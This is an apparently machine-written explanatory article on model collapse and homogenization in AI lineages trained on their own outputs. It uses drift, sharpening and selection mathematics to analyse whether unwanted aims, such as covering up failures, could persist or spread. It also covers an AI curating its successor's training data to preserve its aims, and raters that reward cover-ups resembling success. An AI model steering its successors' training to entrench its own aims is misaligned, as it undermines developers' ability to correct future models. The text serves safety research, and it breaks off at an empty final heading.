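# Homogenization and model collapse in AI lineages trained on their own outputs

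## What a self-trained AI lineage is and what could happen to its aims

A self-trained AI lineage is a chain of AI models in which each model learns at least partly from the output of the one before it. That output may be text, such as worked solutions or sample conversations, or judgments, such as a ranking of several answers to the same request. Researchers call this self-consuming training. Most of the research dates from 2023 or later and grew out of a worry that, as machine-written text fills the web, later models will learn from it even if their developers don't want them to, and their quality may suffer.

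A model that generates training data for its successor has some influence over how the successor behaves. This raises the question of whether unwanted aims would last if AI systems that had them controlled the training of their successors. The aims might drift randomly over many rounds of retraining, narrow until one pattern crowds out the rest, or become so fixed that nobody could change them later. These outcomes need separate evidence, because an aim that has narrowed is not necessarily wrong or hard to change.

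### One turn of the loop

One turn of the loop, called a generation, has four steps. The current model generates a batch of data. A filter then either removes just the duplicates and malformed items or keeps only the answers that a scoring model rates highest. A new model trains on what remains. The new model then replaces the old one and generates the next batch.

Theorists often leave out the filter. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis in mathematics, writes the bare loop as

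Pₖ = Φ(Pₖ₋₁, ξₖ)

where Pₖ is the distribution of outputs that the k-th model produces, ξₖ stands for the luck of which samples happened to turn up, and Φ bundles together the drawing of samples and the fitting of a new model to them. P₀ is the distribution of real data. Only the previous generation appears on the right-hand side. If no example of some pattern turned up in the last batch, the next model never sees one, and the pattern comes back only if the fitting procedure happens to reinvent it.

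Actual pipelines differ from this in ways that change the outcome. One difference is what the developer does with old data. Under replacement, each new batch displaces all earlier data. Under accumulation, new batches are added to the original human data and all earlier batches. A compromise is to keep everything but train each model on a random sample of it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared replacement with accumulation in linear regression, where the mathematics is tractable. Error kept growing with each generation under replacement but soon levelled off under accumulation. Accumulation still dilutes the human data, which make up one eleventh of the total after ten generations if each batch is the same size as the original data.

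A developer may also add new data from outside the loop in every generation. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, tried a version in which 90% of the data added at each generation came from the model and 10% fresh from the original source. Any outside source that enters every generation is an anchor. It need not be text. Running a program to see whether it works can also anchor a lineage, because it is a test against reality.

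A model may also inherit its predecessor's weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. This happens in continued training, where each generation starts from the previous one's weights. In restarted training, every generation starts from the same base model, so only the data passes anything from one generation to the next. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) contrasts early experiments that retrained models from scratch with later ones that repeatedly fine-tuned the same model, which did not necessarily lead to collapse if the share of synthetic data was low enough. The difference could matter a lot for a lineage's aims. Under continued training, a disposition might survive in the weights even if no example of it reached the training set, provided that nothing in the data pushed against it. Under restarted training, it would have to come from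 the data or the base model. In *Position* (2025), a critical review of this literature, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no frontier model whose developers had started it from its predecessor's weights.

### How much of the loop already runs

Parts of the loop are ordinary practice. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes synthetic data as a central ingredient in building language models, where it used to be a niche supplement. It is especially useful in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In January 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a new "constitution" setting out the values and behaviour it wants from them. Claude uses the document to write sample conversations and responses and to rank possible answers. All of this can go into training future versions of Claude, which can then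 inherit its judgments as well as its text.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a shorter chain. Separate expert models were trained for mathematics, coding and other domains, and a single model then learned to match them on text it had generated itself. Synthetic data often help. In a trial for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding filtered, machine-generated questions and answers to pretraining raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9.

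AI systems also do a growing share of the research that produces new models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By October they were completing, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which systems to scale, pause or deploy, and high-level planning still makes up very little of what the agents write.

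AI control over a successor's training is a projection from current practice. It would mean choosing what to generate, what to filter out, which old data to keep and which weights to start from. A system trying to preserve its aims could pick the settings that help them persist if it knew which ones those were, but human researchers do not yet know. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) discuss experiments in which one model passes a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. They point out that this work covers a single round of training, and they think it is worth investigating whether such traits survive many rounds.

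### Eight meanings of model collapse

Most of the theory about long chains of self-trained models comes from research on *model collapse*. In the sense relevant to aims, the term means that a distribution gradually loses its rare parts, and then its spread, as models train on their own outputs or those of their predecessors. Shumailov and colleagues, who first formalised the idea in 2023, distinguished an early stage, in which a model loses information about rare cases, from a late stage, in which it blurs distinct patterns together until its output barely resembles the original data.

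Other authors define model collapse differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern a model's error on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or growth without limit. Four concern the distribution of the model's outputs: its variance shrinks towards zero, whole clusters of real data vanish or merge, rare cases in the tail disappear, or the model starts to produce things that the real data would never support. The last concerns scaling, and counts a model as collapsed if adding more data no longer improves it as much as real data would have.

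Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on a growing dataset that included its own images, and a commonly used error score doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. They called this collapse because the score had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought the leveling off made the same curve better evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

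Shumailov's group fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles and then repeatedly on its own output. Error on real text rose, fell back and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model. Later generations tended towards text to which the original model would have assigned high probability, but they also produced some text that it would never have produced. The group counted this new text as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the models had not collapsed under three of the other definitions of collapse.

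Average error is a poor guide to aims, because a lineage could lose a rare disposition altogether and barely change an average taken over everything it does. Schaeffer and colleagues' own forecast is therefore only partly reassuring. They expect no catastrophic loss of quality, since developers accumulate data rather than discard it, but they do expect some rare data and some clusters to disappear, and cannot tell how many or how fast. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to any measure of collapse other than error. Ott later filled a small part of this gap by proving that when one repeatedly fits a bell curve to accumulated data, its spread settles above zero.

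The forecast also concerns pretraining on web text, and it depends largely on older text remaining available when each new model is trained. But an AI system that curated its successor's post-training data could delete any of that data.

Xie and Hu are more pessimistic, arguing that without real data collapse is inevitable and recovery nearly impossible. Collapse is inevitable in the bare loop with batches of fixed size and a learner that copies exactly, but the claim is too strong for self-consuming training in general. *Position* (2026), a different paper whose title starts with the same word, warns of harm to low-resource communities but allows that models may stabilise if enough real data remain. It states the two definitions of collapse it relies on, the change in scaling and the loss of the tail, and more papers in this literature should state theirs.

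### Loss of variety elsewhere

Mode collapse is a loss of variety within one model. The term comes from image generation, where it describes a generator that covers only some of the kinds of picture in its training data. People now also use it for chatbots. In preference training, developers tune a model towards answers that human or AI raters liked, and afterwards a hundred requests for a joke may produce the same handful of jokes. One round of tuning is enough to cause this, even without successor models. Mode collapse still matters to a lineage because a model with a narrow range produces less varied training data for the next one.

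Homogenization is a loss of differences between the models in a population, and it can occur independently of changes within each model. For example, a hundred models might each have one fixed habit, different from all the others, or all hundred might have the same mixture of many habits. Measuring the variety within a single model would make the second population look healthier, even though a comparison between its models would show no differences.

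*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) describes knowledge collapse as a continuous narrowing of ideas in society, which some theorists expect to follow from model collapse. Other kinds of collapse can flatten a distribution instead of narrowing it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list this collapse to uniformity among related phenomena in the literature.

### Aims as shares of behaviour

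The terms "homogenization" and "model collapse" were not coined to describe aims. Applying them to a model's aims requires describing those aims as something that can lose its rare parts, which can be done by measuring *dispositions*, or tendencies to behave in a certain way. Researchers can put the model in many situations where it has a choice, sort its outputs by the disposition they express, and count how many fall into each group. The shares form a distribution, which can shift, narrow or lose its tail like any other.

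*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) describes such a lineage formally, using population genetics. It treats a model's knowledge as a probability distribution over discrete items, each of which can be a capability, a fact or a mode of behaviour. A successor fits its own distribution to a finite number of samples from its parent, with or without some real data mixed in. The items correspond to gene variants, whose shares can change through chance in sampling alone.

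Suppose a lineage's outputs express three dispositions, A, B and C, in shares of 90%, 9% and 1%. These could be ways of handling a task that has gone wrong, such as admitting it, quietly trying something else, or covering it up. The letters could equally stand for three other dispositions, and the shares don't indicate which ones people would want. Later sections examine what happens to this lineage under different forces.

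If C appears in 1% of outputs, it may occur at random across all situations, or every time in one rare kind of situation. A simple count gives the same share in both cases. But in the second case, C can drop out of the training data just because nobody posed that situation when the batch was generated.

A harder problem is that an aim may be one structure that governs many outputs. Suppose a model aims to please whoever grades it. This aim usually produces honest, useful answers, which an observer counts as A, but occasionally produces a cover-up, which the observer counts as C. A and C are then not rivals with separate shares, because the same aim produces both. If a filter removed every C from the training data, the observer could count C as extinct even though the aim remained and could produce C again when the circumstances returned. This shared structure could also make a lineage more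 fragile than the shares suggest. If a round of training disturbed it, every disposition that depends on it might shift at once, which an observer expecting a gradual loss of rare variants would not predict.

Aims can also be recorded in a written text. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. Such a document is not resampled with each generation, so every new model can train on the exact original, including sentences that occur only once. This does not guarantee that the model will adopt what the text says, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may fall short of it. The text is also not fully independent of the models, because Claude writes many of the training examples that interpret it, and Anthropic asked earlier Claude models for comments while drafting the current version.

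## How random sampling alone narrows a lineage

In the simplest mathematical model of a self-trained lineage, random drift causes collapse. Even if no filter, rater or quirk of the learner favours any disposition over another, one disposition, determined at random, is certain to take over the lineage eventually.

In the lineage described earlier, 90% of outputs express A, 9% express B and 1% express C. Suppose each model generates 100 outputs and its successor exactly reproduces their shares. The first batch might happen to contain 93 As, seven Bs and no C. The successor then produces the next batch with shares of 93%, 7% and 0%. These shares have no tendency to return to their original values, because the successor was trained only on the batch.

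### The Wright-Fisher model

Population geneticists call this process the Wright-Fisher model and use it for gene variants that neither help nor harm their carriers. In a population of fixed size n, each member of a new generation copies the variant of a randomly chosen member of the previous one. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* that language models retrained on their own text follow the same scheme, with words in place of gene variants. Riis (2026) proved in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the match is exact for a model that learns only how often each word occurs. The proof does not depend on the items being words, so it also covers dispositions, as long as each successor copies the shares it observes.

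If a disposition has share p, it appears np times on average in a batch of n, so its expected share in the next generation is also p. Its actual share varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. C will almost certainly die out, even though its expected share is 1% in every generation.

Random sampling alone can reduce a lineage to a single pattern because a pattern that disappears from one batch cannot return in a later one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, made the argument with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Any mixture of patterns has some chance, however small, of leading to a batch that contains only one, and every later batch then contains only that pattern. Given unlimited time, the lineage reaches this state, which geneticists call fixation, with probability 1.

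Because a disposition's expected share stays constant, its probability of ending alone equals its starting share. At fixation, its share is either 0 or 100%, and the average over all possible lineages must still equal the share at the start. So A ends alone with a probability of 90%, B with 9% and C with 1%. The disposition that remains is, in effect, a single random draw from the first model's outputs. Shumailov and colleagues accordingly give 1 − q as the probability of losing a pattern whose original share is q. This is the probability of losing it at some point, which is usually far higher than the probability of losing it in the next generation.

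With batches of 100, C is missing from the first batch 37% of the time, and by the tenth generation about 84% of lineages have lost it. C's average share across all lineages stays at 1%, so its average share in the remaining 16% has risen to about 6%. An average over thousands of lineages would therefore show no change, even though C most likely vanishes early in any one lineage.

If C is a dangerous disposition, neutral drift doesn't change how common it is on average. If 1% of outputs show the behaviour, drift eventually leaves a 1% chance that all of the lineage's outputs show it and a 99% chance that none do. Whether that is an improvement depends on the behaviour. An occasional careless answer does limited harm, and a lineage that has lost the habit is better than one that keeps it. But a 1% chance of a lineage that always covers up its failures could be worse than a 1% rate of cover-ups,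 particularly if people rely on the other 99% of outputs to catch them.

### How fast diversity decays

Heterozygosity, a measure of diversity borrowed from genetics, is the chance that two outputs picked at random express different dispositions. If the dispositions have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, heterozygosity is H = 1 − Σpᵢ². For A, B and C, this gives 1 − (0.9² + 0.09² + 0.01²), or about 0.18.

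Its expected value one generation later follows from a short argument. Pick two outputs of the new model. With probability 1/n, both trace back to the same item in the training batch, in which case they can't differ. Otherwise they trace back to two separate items, each an independent draw from the old model, and they differ with the old probability. Expected diversity therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each generation:

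Hₜ = H₀(1 − 1/n)ᵗ

Gilestro checked a simulation against this formula and found that they agreed to within 0.5%. Diversity halves in about 69 generations when n = 100 and in about 690,000 when n = 1,000,000. The average time until only one of A, B and C survives is of the same order, about 0.65n generations according to a standard approximation from population genetics, −2nΣ(1 − pᵢ)ln(1 − pᵢ).

Rare dispositions can disappear long before drift noticeably reduces overall diversity. Common dispositions account for nearly all of that diversity, and large batches make its loss too slow to matter, since nobody will train 690,000 successive models. If a rare disposition's share is p, the chance that a batch of n contains no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares the two timescales.

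| Independent draws per generation (n) | Generations until diversity halves | Chance that one batch misses a 1% disposition | Chance that one batch misses a 0.01% disposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 690 | 0.004% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 6,900 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 690,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With n = 1,000 samples per generation, a lineage loses only 1% of its diversity over ten generations. But a disposition that appears once in ten thousand outputs has a 90% chance of disappearing in the first generation.

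A disposition tends to survive longer the more examples it has in a typical batch. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) showed in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that the time a lineage takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original data. Under the recursion in their proof, a disposition that starts with one expected example per batch is more likely than not to be gone after two generations. The probability of extinction reaches one half after about 27 generations if it starts with ten examples, and after nearly 290 if it starts with a hundred.

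### Why a large batch may hold few independent draws

The n in these formulas counts independent draws, and a batch of text contains far fewer of these than tokens. Suppose a disposition appears once per conversation, as when a model either admits or hides a failed test. A million tokens, in conversations of a thousand tokens each, then provide a thousand draws.

Riis also points out that the word frequencies in a single text, even a very long one, need not match those of the process that generated it, because each word depends on the words before it. The theory therefore treats a corpus as a collection of separate texts.

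Separate texts can also resemble one another. Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several members of one household, and they correct for it with an effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of outputs in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between outputs within a cluster. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. If ρ is 0.1, the million answers count as only about 9,900 independent ones. If the prompt fully determines which disposition appears, ρ is 1, and they count as 1,000. Diversity then halves in 690 generations, instead of the 690,000 it would take if all the answers were independent.

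Random sampling can entirely miss a disposition that appears only in one rare kind of situation. If one prompt in ten thousand poses that situation, a set of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of leaving it out, and generating more answers to each prompt doesn't help. Reusing a fixed list of prompts removes this source of chance, but only for the situations on the list.

Effective sample size therefore differs between dispositions within the same batch. A stylistic habit that shows in every sentence may be sampled a huge number of times, while a response to being threatened with shutdown may be sampled only a few times. A large token count doesn't show that the second disposition is safe from being lost through random sampling.

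### How far the average wanders

Some dispositions come in degrees, such as how readily a model asks for permission, and researchers could score each output on a scale. If the scores follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation describe the distribution completely. Each new model estimates both from n outputs of its predecessor, then generates outputs whose scores follow the estimated curve. As with A, B and C, the spread eventually disappears. The average also moves before then, and the remaining question is how far.

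This depends on how the new model estimates the spread. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which picks the curve that makes the observed data most probable, uses the mean squared distance of the n outputs from their own average. The outputs are closer to that average than to the true mean, so the estimate is slightly too small on average. The expected variance (the square of the standard deviation) is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each generation, as H is.

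Meanwhile the average takes a random step in each generation, and the expected square of the step is the current variance divided by n. Because the steps have no preferred direction, their expected squares simply add up. If σ₀² is the variance at the start, the expected squared wander over the whole life of the lineage is

(σ₀²/n) × [1 + (1 − 1/n) + (1 − 1/n)² + …] = (σ₀²/n) × n = σ₀²

The lineage typically moves about one initial standard deviation and then stops, regardless of batch size. Larger batches make each step smaller, but they also make the spread last longer, so the lineage takes more steps.

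Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, proved that when a lineage pools all its data, the expected variance the fitted curve has lost equals the expected squared distance its average has moved from its starting value, in every generation. The same equality holds for Wright-Fisher drift, with shares in place of averages. In both models, the variety lost within a lineage becomes uncertainty about where the lineage will end up.

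This limits how far drift can move a lineage's aims. The resting point has the same expected value and variance as a single output of the first model. A lineage that begins moderately cautious may end up somewhat more or less cautious, with every output cautious to the same degree. By Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, the chance of ending ten or more initial standard deviations from the initial mean is at most 1%. If a lineage moves much further than that, something other than sampling has probably acted on it.

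Shumailov and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to contradict this. They also fitted bell curves with a fixed sample size, and they found that the spread vanishes with probability 1 while the expected squared distance from the original grows without limit. Their result differs because they used the unbiased estimate of the variance, which divides by n − 1 instead of n to correct for the sample's tendency to underestimate the spread. With that correction, the expected variance stays at σ₀², so the expected squared drift of the average grows by σ₀²/n in every generation.

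The spread can vanish almost surely even though its expected value stays constant. As a simpler example, suppose that in each generation the spread is equally likely to grow by half or shrink by half. The expected multiplier is exactly 1. But one rise and one fall together multiply the spread by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so in a typical lineage, with about as many rises as falls, the spread shrinks steadily. In a very few lineages, long runs of rises make the spread enormous, which keeps the expected value constant.

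In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, Xu, He and Cheng (2025) simulated 10,000 lineages. They held the average at its known value and had each generation re-estimate only the variance, from 100 samples. The variance started at 1. It had fallen below 0.05 in about 10% of lineages after 100 generations, and in over 70% after 500. Yet by then the largest variance in any lineage exceeded 10,000, and the mean squared error over all lineages exceeded 12,000. One lineage must have supplied most of that error, since an error of 10,000 is 100 million when squared, which adds 10,000 to the mean over 10,000 lineages.

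Shumailov and colleagues describe their theorem as showing that later models diverge arbitrarily far from the original. This is true of the expected distance, but any single lineage settles at a finite distance because its steps shrink along with its spread. Xu and colleagues argue that the single lineage is what matters, since developers run a training chain once and don't average over thousands of repetitions.

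The maximum-likelihood result is probably the better guide to language models, because standard training on text is a form of maximum-likelihood fitting. But a language model is not a bell curve, so the exact figure of one standard deviation may not carry over.

### Growing batches and growing pools

Drift slows as n increases, so a developer could in principle preserve some diversity indefinitely by increasing the batch size fast enough. If the batch sizes are n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, the expected share of diversity that survives is (1 − 1/n₁)(1 − 1/n₂)(1 − 1/n₃)…, and this product stays above zero exactly when the sum 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + … is finite. If the first batch has 100 samples and each later batch is twice as large as the one before, the sum is 0.02, and the lineage always keeps at least 98% of its initial diversity in expectation.

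Xu and colleagues derived the same condition for drift in the average. When the variance is known, generation t adds the variance divided by its batch size, nₜ, to the expected squared error, so the error stays bounded if these additions have a finite sum. This requires the batch size to grow faster than linearly with t, for example as t^1.1.

Batches must grow faster if the fitting errors tend to go in one direction. Xu and colleagues worked out a case in which every fit is off by 1/√n in the same direction. These errors accumulate over many generations, whereas random errors partly cancel, so the batches must grow faster than t². A small consistent bias can therefore do more damage than a much larger random error.

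*Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) objects to the whole strategy, describing such growth in batch size as infeasible over many generations. If batch size grows as t to the power 1.5, for example, the hundredth batch is a thousand times the size of the first.

But the condition applies to chains that never end, and a finite chain that fails it may lose very little diversity. Batch sizes of 100, 200, 300 and so on fail it because the sum of their reciprocals grows without limit, but that sum grows so slowly that the lineage would lose only about 13% of its diversity in a million generations. For any chain a laboratory might actually run, the effective size of the first few batches matters more than the growth rule.

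Keeping old data takes fewer resources than generating ever larger batches. Riis considers a developer who replaces only a fraction α of the corpus in each generation. For a synthetic batch of a given size, drift then adds α² times as much variance as under full replacement, so replacing a tenth of the corpus slows drift a hundredfold. Patterns missing from the new batch also survive in the documents that remain.

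If the developer discards nothing, the error stays bounded even when every batch is the same size. After t generations, a new batch makes up only about 1/t of the pool, so the square of the shift it causes in the average falls roughly as 1/t², and these squares have a finite sum. Turgeman and Tirer proved that even if every batch after the first is synthetic, the expected squared distance between the average and its starting value never exceeds 2/n₀ times the original variance, where n₀ is the number of real samples at the start. With 100 real samples, the root-mean-square shift is at most about 0.14 standard deviations, compared with a full standard deviation when each batch replaces the last.

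In their simulations, which began with 20 real samples and added ten synthetic ones in each of 100,000 generations, the squared error rose by 74%, then levelled off without falling again. A pool of this kind preserves the sampling errors of its first batch. Correcting them requires fresh real data, whose shares of the pool, summed over the generations, must grow without limit. They also trained an image generator this way, and its quality stayed within bounds but never improved on its starting level.

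Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, reached a similar conclusion for maximum-likelihood fitting more generally. Under standard assumptions, a lineage that accumulates data avoids collapse if its sample size grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of generations, which is very slow growth. They also constructed cases that break these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the same fitting method would find the right answer given enough real data. These cases are artificial, but they show that accumulating data does not always prevent collapse.

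A system that chooses which old data to keep could therefore speed up or slow drift by changing how much it discards, even if it favours no disposition.

### How trained models differ from perfect copiers

Wright-Fisher drift assumes a successor that copies observed shares exactly, which no neural network does. Gilestro measured how networks depart from this assumption by running several kinds through the same loop on data whose true distribution was known. An image model sharpened the distribution by concentrating probability on the most common patterns, and it lost variety faster than drift predicts. Two sequence-generating networks smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost variety more slowly but kept producing spurious items. Gilestro reproduced both effects by adding a single adjustable bias to the copying step.

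The sharpening model was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and generate new ones. Gilestro trained it on handwritten digits, sorted into 30 kinds by numeral and stroke thickness, with some kinds much rarer than others. A fresh copy then trained only on images generated by the previous copy, and so on for 15 generations. A separate classifier counted the kinds that remained. By the end of the experiment, which had four replicates, only one kind was left, a blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10% of the training data in every generation, all 30 kinds survived.

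Sampling alone could hardly have caused so fast a collapse. For 30 kinds in roughly equal numbers, the approximation above gives an average of nearly 2n generations until only one kind is left, so a collapse within 15 generations would correspond to an effective sample of about eight images. The experiment is good evidence that self-training can destroy variety quickly, but most of the speed must have come from the learner.

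Smoothing can hide losses. A network that gives every pattern some small probability will appear to have kept them all, even if their proportions are badly wrong. Gilestro found that counting surviving patterns overstated the health of such networks, and instead measured their distance from the true distribution. Smoothing also weakens the rule that lost variants never return. If C vanished from the training data, a smoothing learner might still produce it occasionally, and it could then spread again. This is a reason not to rely on a dangerous disposition's absence from a batch as evidence that drift has eliminated it.

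Language models can lose the context for a pattern before they lose the pattern. Riis used Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction to train a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, or from a shorter context if that pair wasn't in its training data. Over ten generations, rare word combinations disappeared first. The model then relied more on the shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic but stayed fluent. Dispositions might erode similarly, so that a lineage keeps a response but loses the particular circumstances in which it was appropriate. This is a conjecture, since the experiment dealt only with words.

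The best-known language-model chain, by Shumailov and colleagues, is a poor test of pure drift. They cut Wikipedia articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had OPT-125M write a continuation of each block, and used the continuations as the next training set. They repeated the experiment five times. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 115 to 34. Performance then worsened with training on generated data, as described earlier. In one example, the models first continued a passage about medieval church towers with muddled architectural history, but by the ninth generation they produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

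Two parts of this design depart from neutral sampling. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable sequences instead of drawing words at random, so common patterns had an advantage at every step. The prompts came from the original articles in every generation, so the models kept receiving real text. The result is historically important because it showed degradation in an actual language model, but it doesn't show how much of the damage came from finite samples.

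In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image generators on a mixture of T-shirts and bags over six rounds, with only 128 images per round. Some of these were fresh real images and the rest came from the previous model. They counted a chain of models as failed if the most typical bags, as scored by a classifier, fell below half their original share. They compared these failures with the predictions of a model that simply copies proportions.

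More chains failed than would be expected from copying alone. When bags made up 20% of the real data and each round included eight real images, 42% of chains failed, compared with a predicted 22%. With 72 real images per round, 9% failed, compared with a predicted 4%. In these experiments, the learner's errors roughly doubled the risk from sampling.

The same study shows how a rare pattern can decay unnoticed. When the researchers added noise to the generated images between rounds, the classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags after six rounds. But the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share, compared with 82% without the noise. The classifier was labelling distorted T-shirts as bags, while realistic bags had moved away from the centre of the category. A count of honest admissions of failure could mislead in the same way if outputs that only resemble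 them replaced the genuine ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found a way to forecast such losses with less computation. They trained many single successors on batches with different numbers of rare examples, recorded what each produced, and combined the results mathematically into a six-round forecast. Across the four Fashion-MNIST settings with bags at 20%, two of which had added noise, the predicted failure rates were off by 3.1 percentage points on average, compared with 10.8 for simple copying.

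On two-dimensional test data, the method was accurate to within 2.6 to 5.7 points for nine of ten learners. For the tenth, a type of diffusion model, the average error was 16.4 points. That model produced more and more outliers over successive rounds, so its behaviour in the first round was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the sixth. A developer who tested whether a disposition survives one round of retraining, and extrapolated to later rounds, would risk the same error.

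## What decides which pattern a lineage narrows to

Under neutral drift, chance determines which disposition takes over a lineage. Real training loops also contain forces that push in a consistent direction. Sampling settings can favour whatever is already common (sharpening), a filter can favour whatever scores well (selection), and a network may learn some patterns more readily than others (learner bias). A lineage that starts from the same 90% A, 9% B and 1% C can end differently depending on which of these forces acts on it.

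### Sharpening

A language model writes one token at a time by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Developers often adjust these probabilities before the draw with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, lower temperatures make likely tokens likelier, and higher ones shift probability towards unlikely tokens.

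Suppose that a single token determines which disposition an answer expresses, and that each successor reproduces the shares in its training data. Sampling at temperature 0.8 raises each share to the power 1.25, and the results are rescaled to sum to 100%. One generation takes A from 90% to 94.4%, B from 9% to 5.3% and C from 1% to 0.3%. Over t generations the power compounds to 1.25ᵗ. After five generations it is about 3, A has 99.9%, and C appears in about one output in a million. Larger batches don't prevent this, because the calculation already assumes unlimited samples.

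Nucleus sampling, another common setting, drops unlikely tokens altogether. With a threshold of 0.95, it keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them until their probabilities total at least 95%. A and B together pass the threshold, so C disappears in the first generation. If a developer combines this threshold with a temperature of 0.8, only A is left after two generations.

Sharpening acts on tokens, however, so a disposition with a stock phrase can overtake a far more common one that the model expresses in many ways. Suppose that answers expressing A open with any of 100 words, each of which opens 0.9% of all answers, while B and C each have one fixed opening word. Sampling at temperature 0.8 then cuts A's share from 90% to 84% in one generation, and after five generations B's share is 92%.

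### Selection

Many pipelines score outputs before training on them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when a developer repeats this process. Their motivating case was Midjourney, an image generator that offers users four pictures per request. Pictures that users chose to enlarge ended up in a public dataset that later models could train on.

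In their model, a curator looks at K outputs and picks one, with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is the score of output x and exp(y) means e to the power y. The successor trains only on the picks. As K grows, the update approaches

pₜ₊₁(x) ∝ pₜ(x) · exp(r(x))

where pₜ(x) is the probability that generation t produces x. Each generation multiplies the odds between two outputs by the same factor, so a small advantage in score compounds.

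Suppose a rater scores pattern A at 0, B at 0.5 and C at 1, as it might if C is a cover-up that looks like success. After three generations, A still has 60% of outputs and C only 13%. By generation 5, C leads with 43%, and by generation 10 it has 94%. Someone who checked the lineage early would see that most outputs were still healthy and that their share was falling slowly.

These figures assume that C survives the first few rounds. If the rater has only 100 candidates, there is a 37% chance that none of them expresses C. B is then the highest-scoring disposition left, and it climbs instead, from 9% to about 94% in ten generations. Sampling luck in the first batch can therefore determine which disposition the filter amplifies.

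The number of candidates, K, also matters because it limits how fast a rare disposition can spread. Ferbach and colleagues proved that no output's probability can grow more than K-fold in one generation. If the rater compares outputs in pairs (K = 2), C reaches only about 25% by generation 10.

They also proved that the average of exp(r) rises in each generation by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r). In the example, with K very large, the average starts at 1.08 and gains 0.06 in the first generation, when nearly every output is A. It gains 0.27 in the sixth, when all three dispositions are common, and 0.03 in the eleventh, when selection has made nearly every output C and removed most of the variance.

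In the long run, the lineage converges on the best-scored outputs that the first model could produce, in their original proportions. Under the proof's assumptions, selection never creates an output that scores higher than these. It also doesn't change the proportions of outputs with equal scores. If a rater mistook every C for an A and gave both the top score, their ratio would stay at 90 to 1, apart from random drift.

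Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory with an image generator and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. In each of ten rounds, they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500, favouring those with higher classifier scores, and retrained the generator on them. When the score was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the output collapsed to airplanes.

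The researchers also scored images by the classifier's confidence, regardless of class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class shares became more and more unequal. A rater who rewarded only clear, confident answers might likewise favour one disposition without meaning to. When the researchers mixed in two real images for every curated one, the classes stayed roughly equal while the average score still rose.

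### Repeated curation as preference training

Repeated curation is mathematically equivalent to a form of preference training. In standard preference training, developers maximise a model's average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. If p₀ is the distribution of the starting model's outputs, the best trade-off is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

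Repeating the curation update t times gives p₀(x) · exp(t · r(x)), which is the same formula with β = 1/t. Ten generations of curation therefore have the same effect as preference training with β = 0.1, a tenth of the penalty that corresponds to one generation.

Developers penalize a model for moving away from its starting point partly to stop it from exploiting flaws in the score. A self-training lineage can erode that protection even if every round is equally mild, because the starting point for each round is the previous model. If the penalty were always based on distance from the first model, repeating the training would not move the lineage any further, since the best trade-off between score and penalty would be the same each time.

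### Preferences that change with the model

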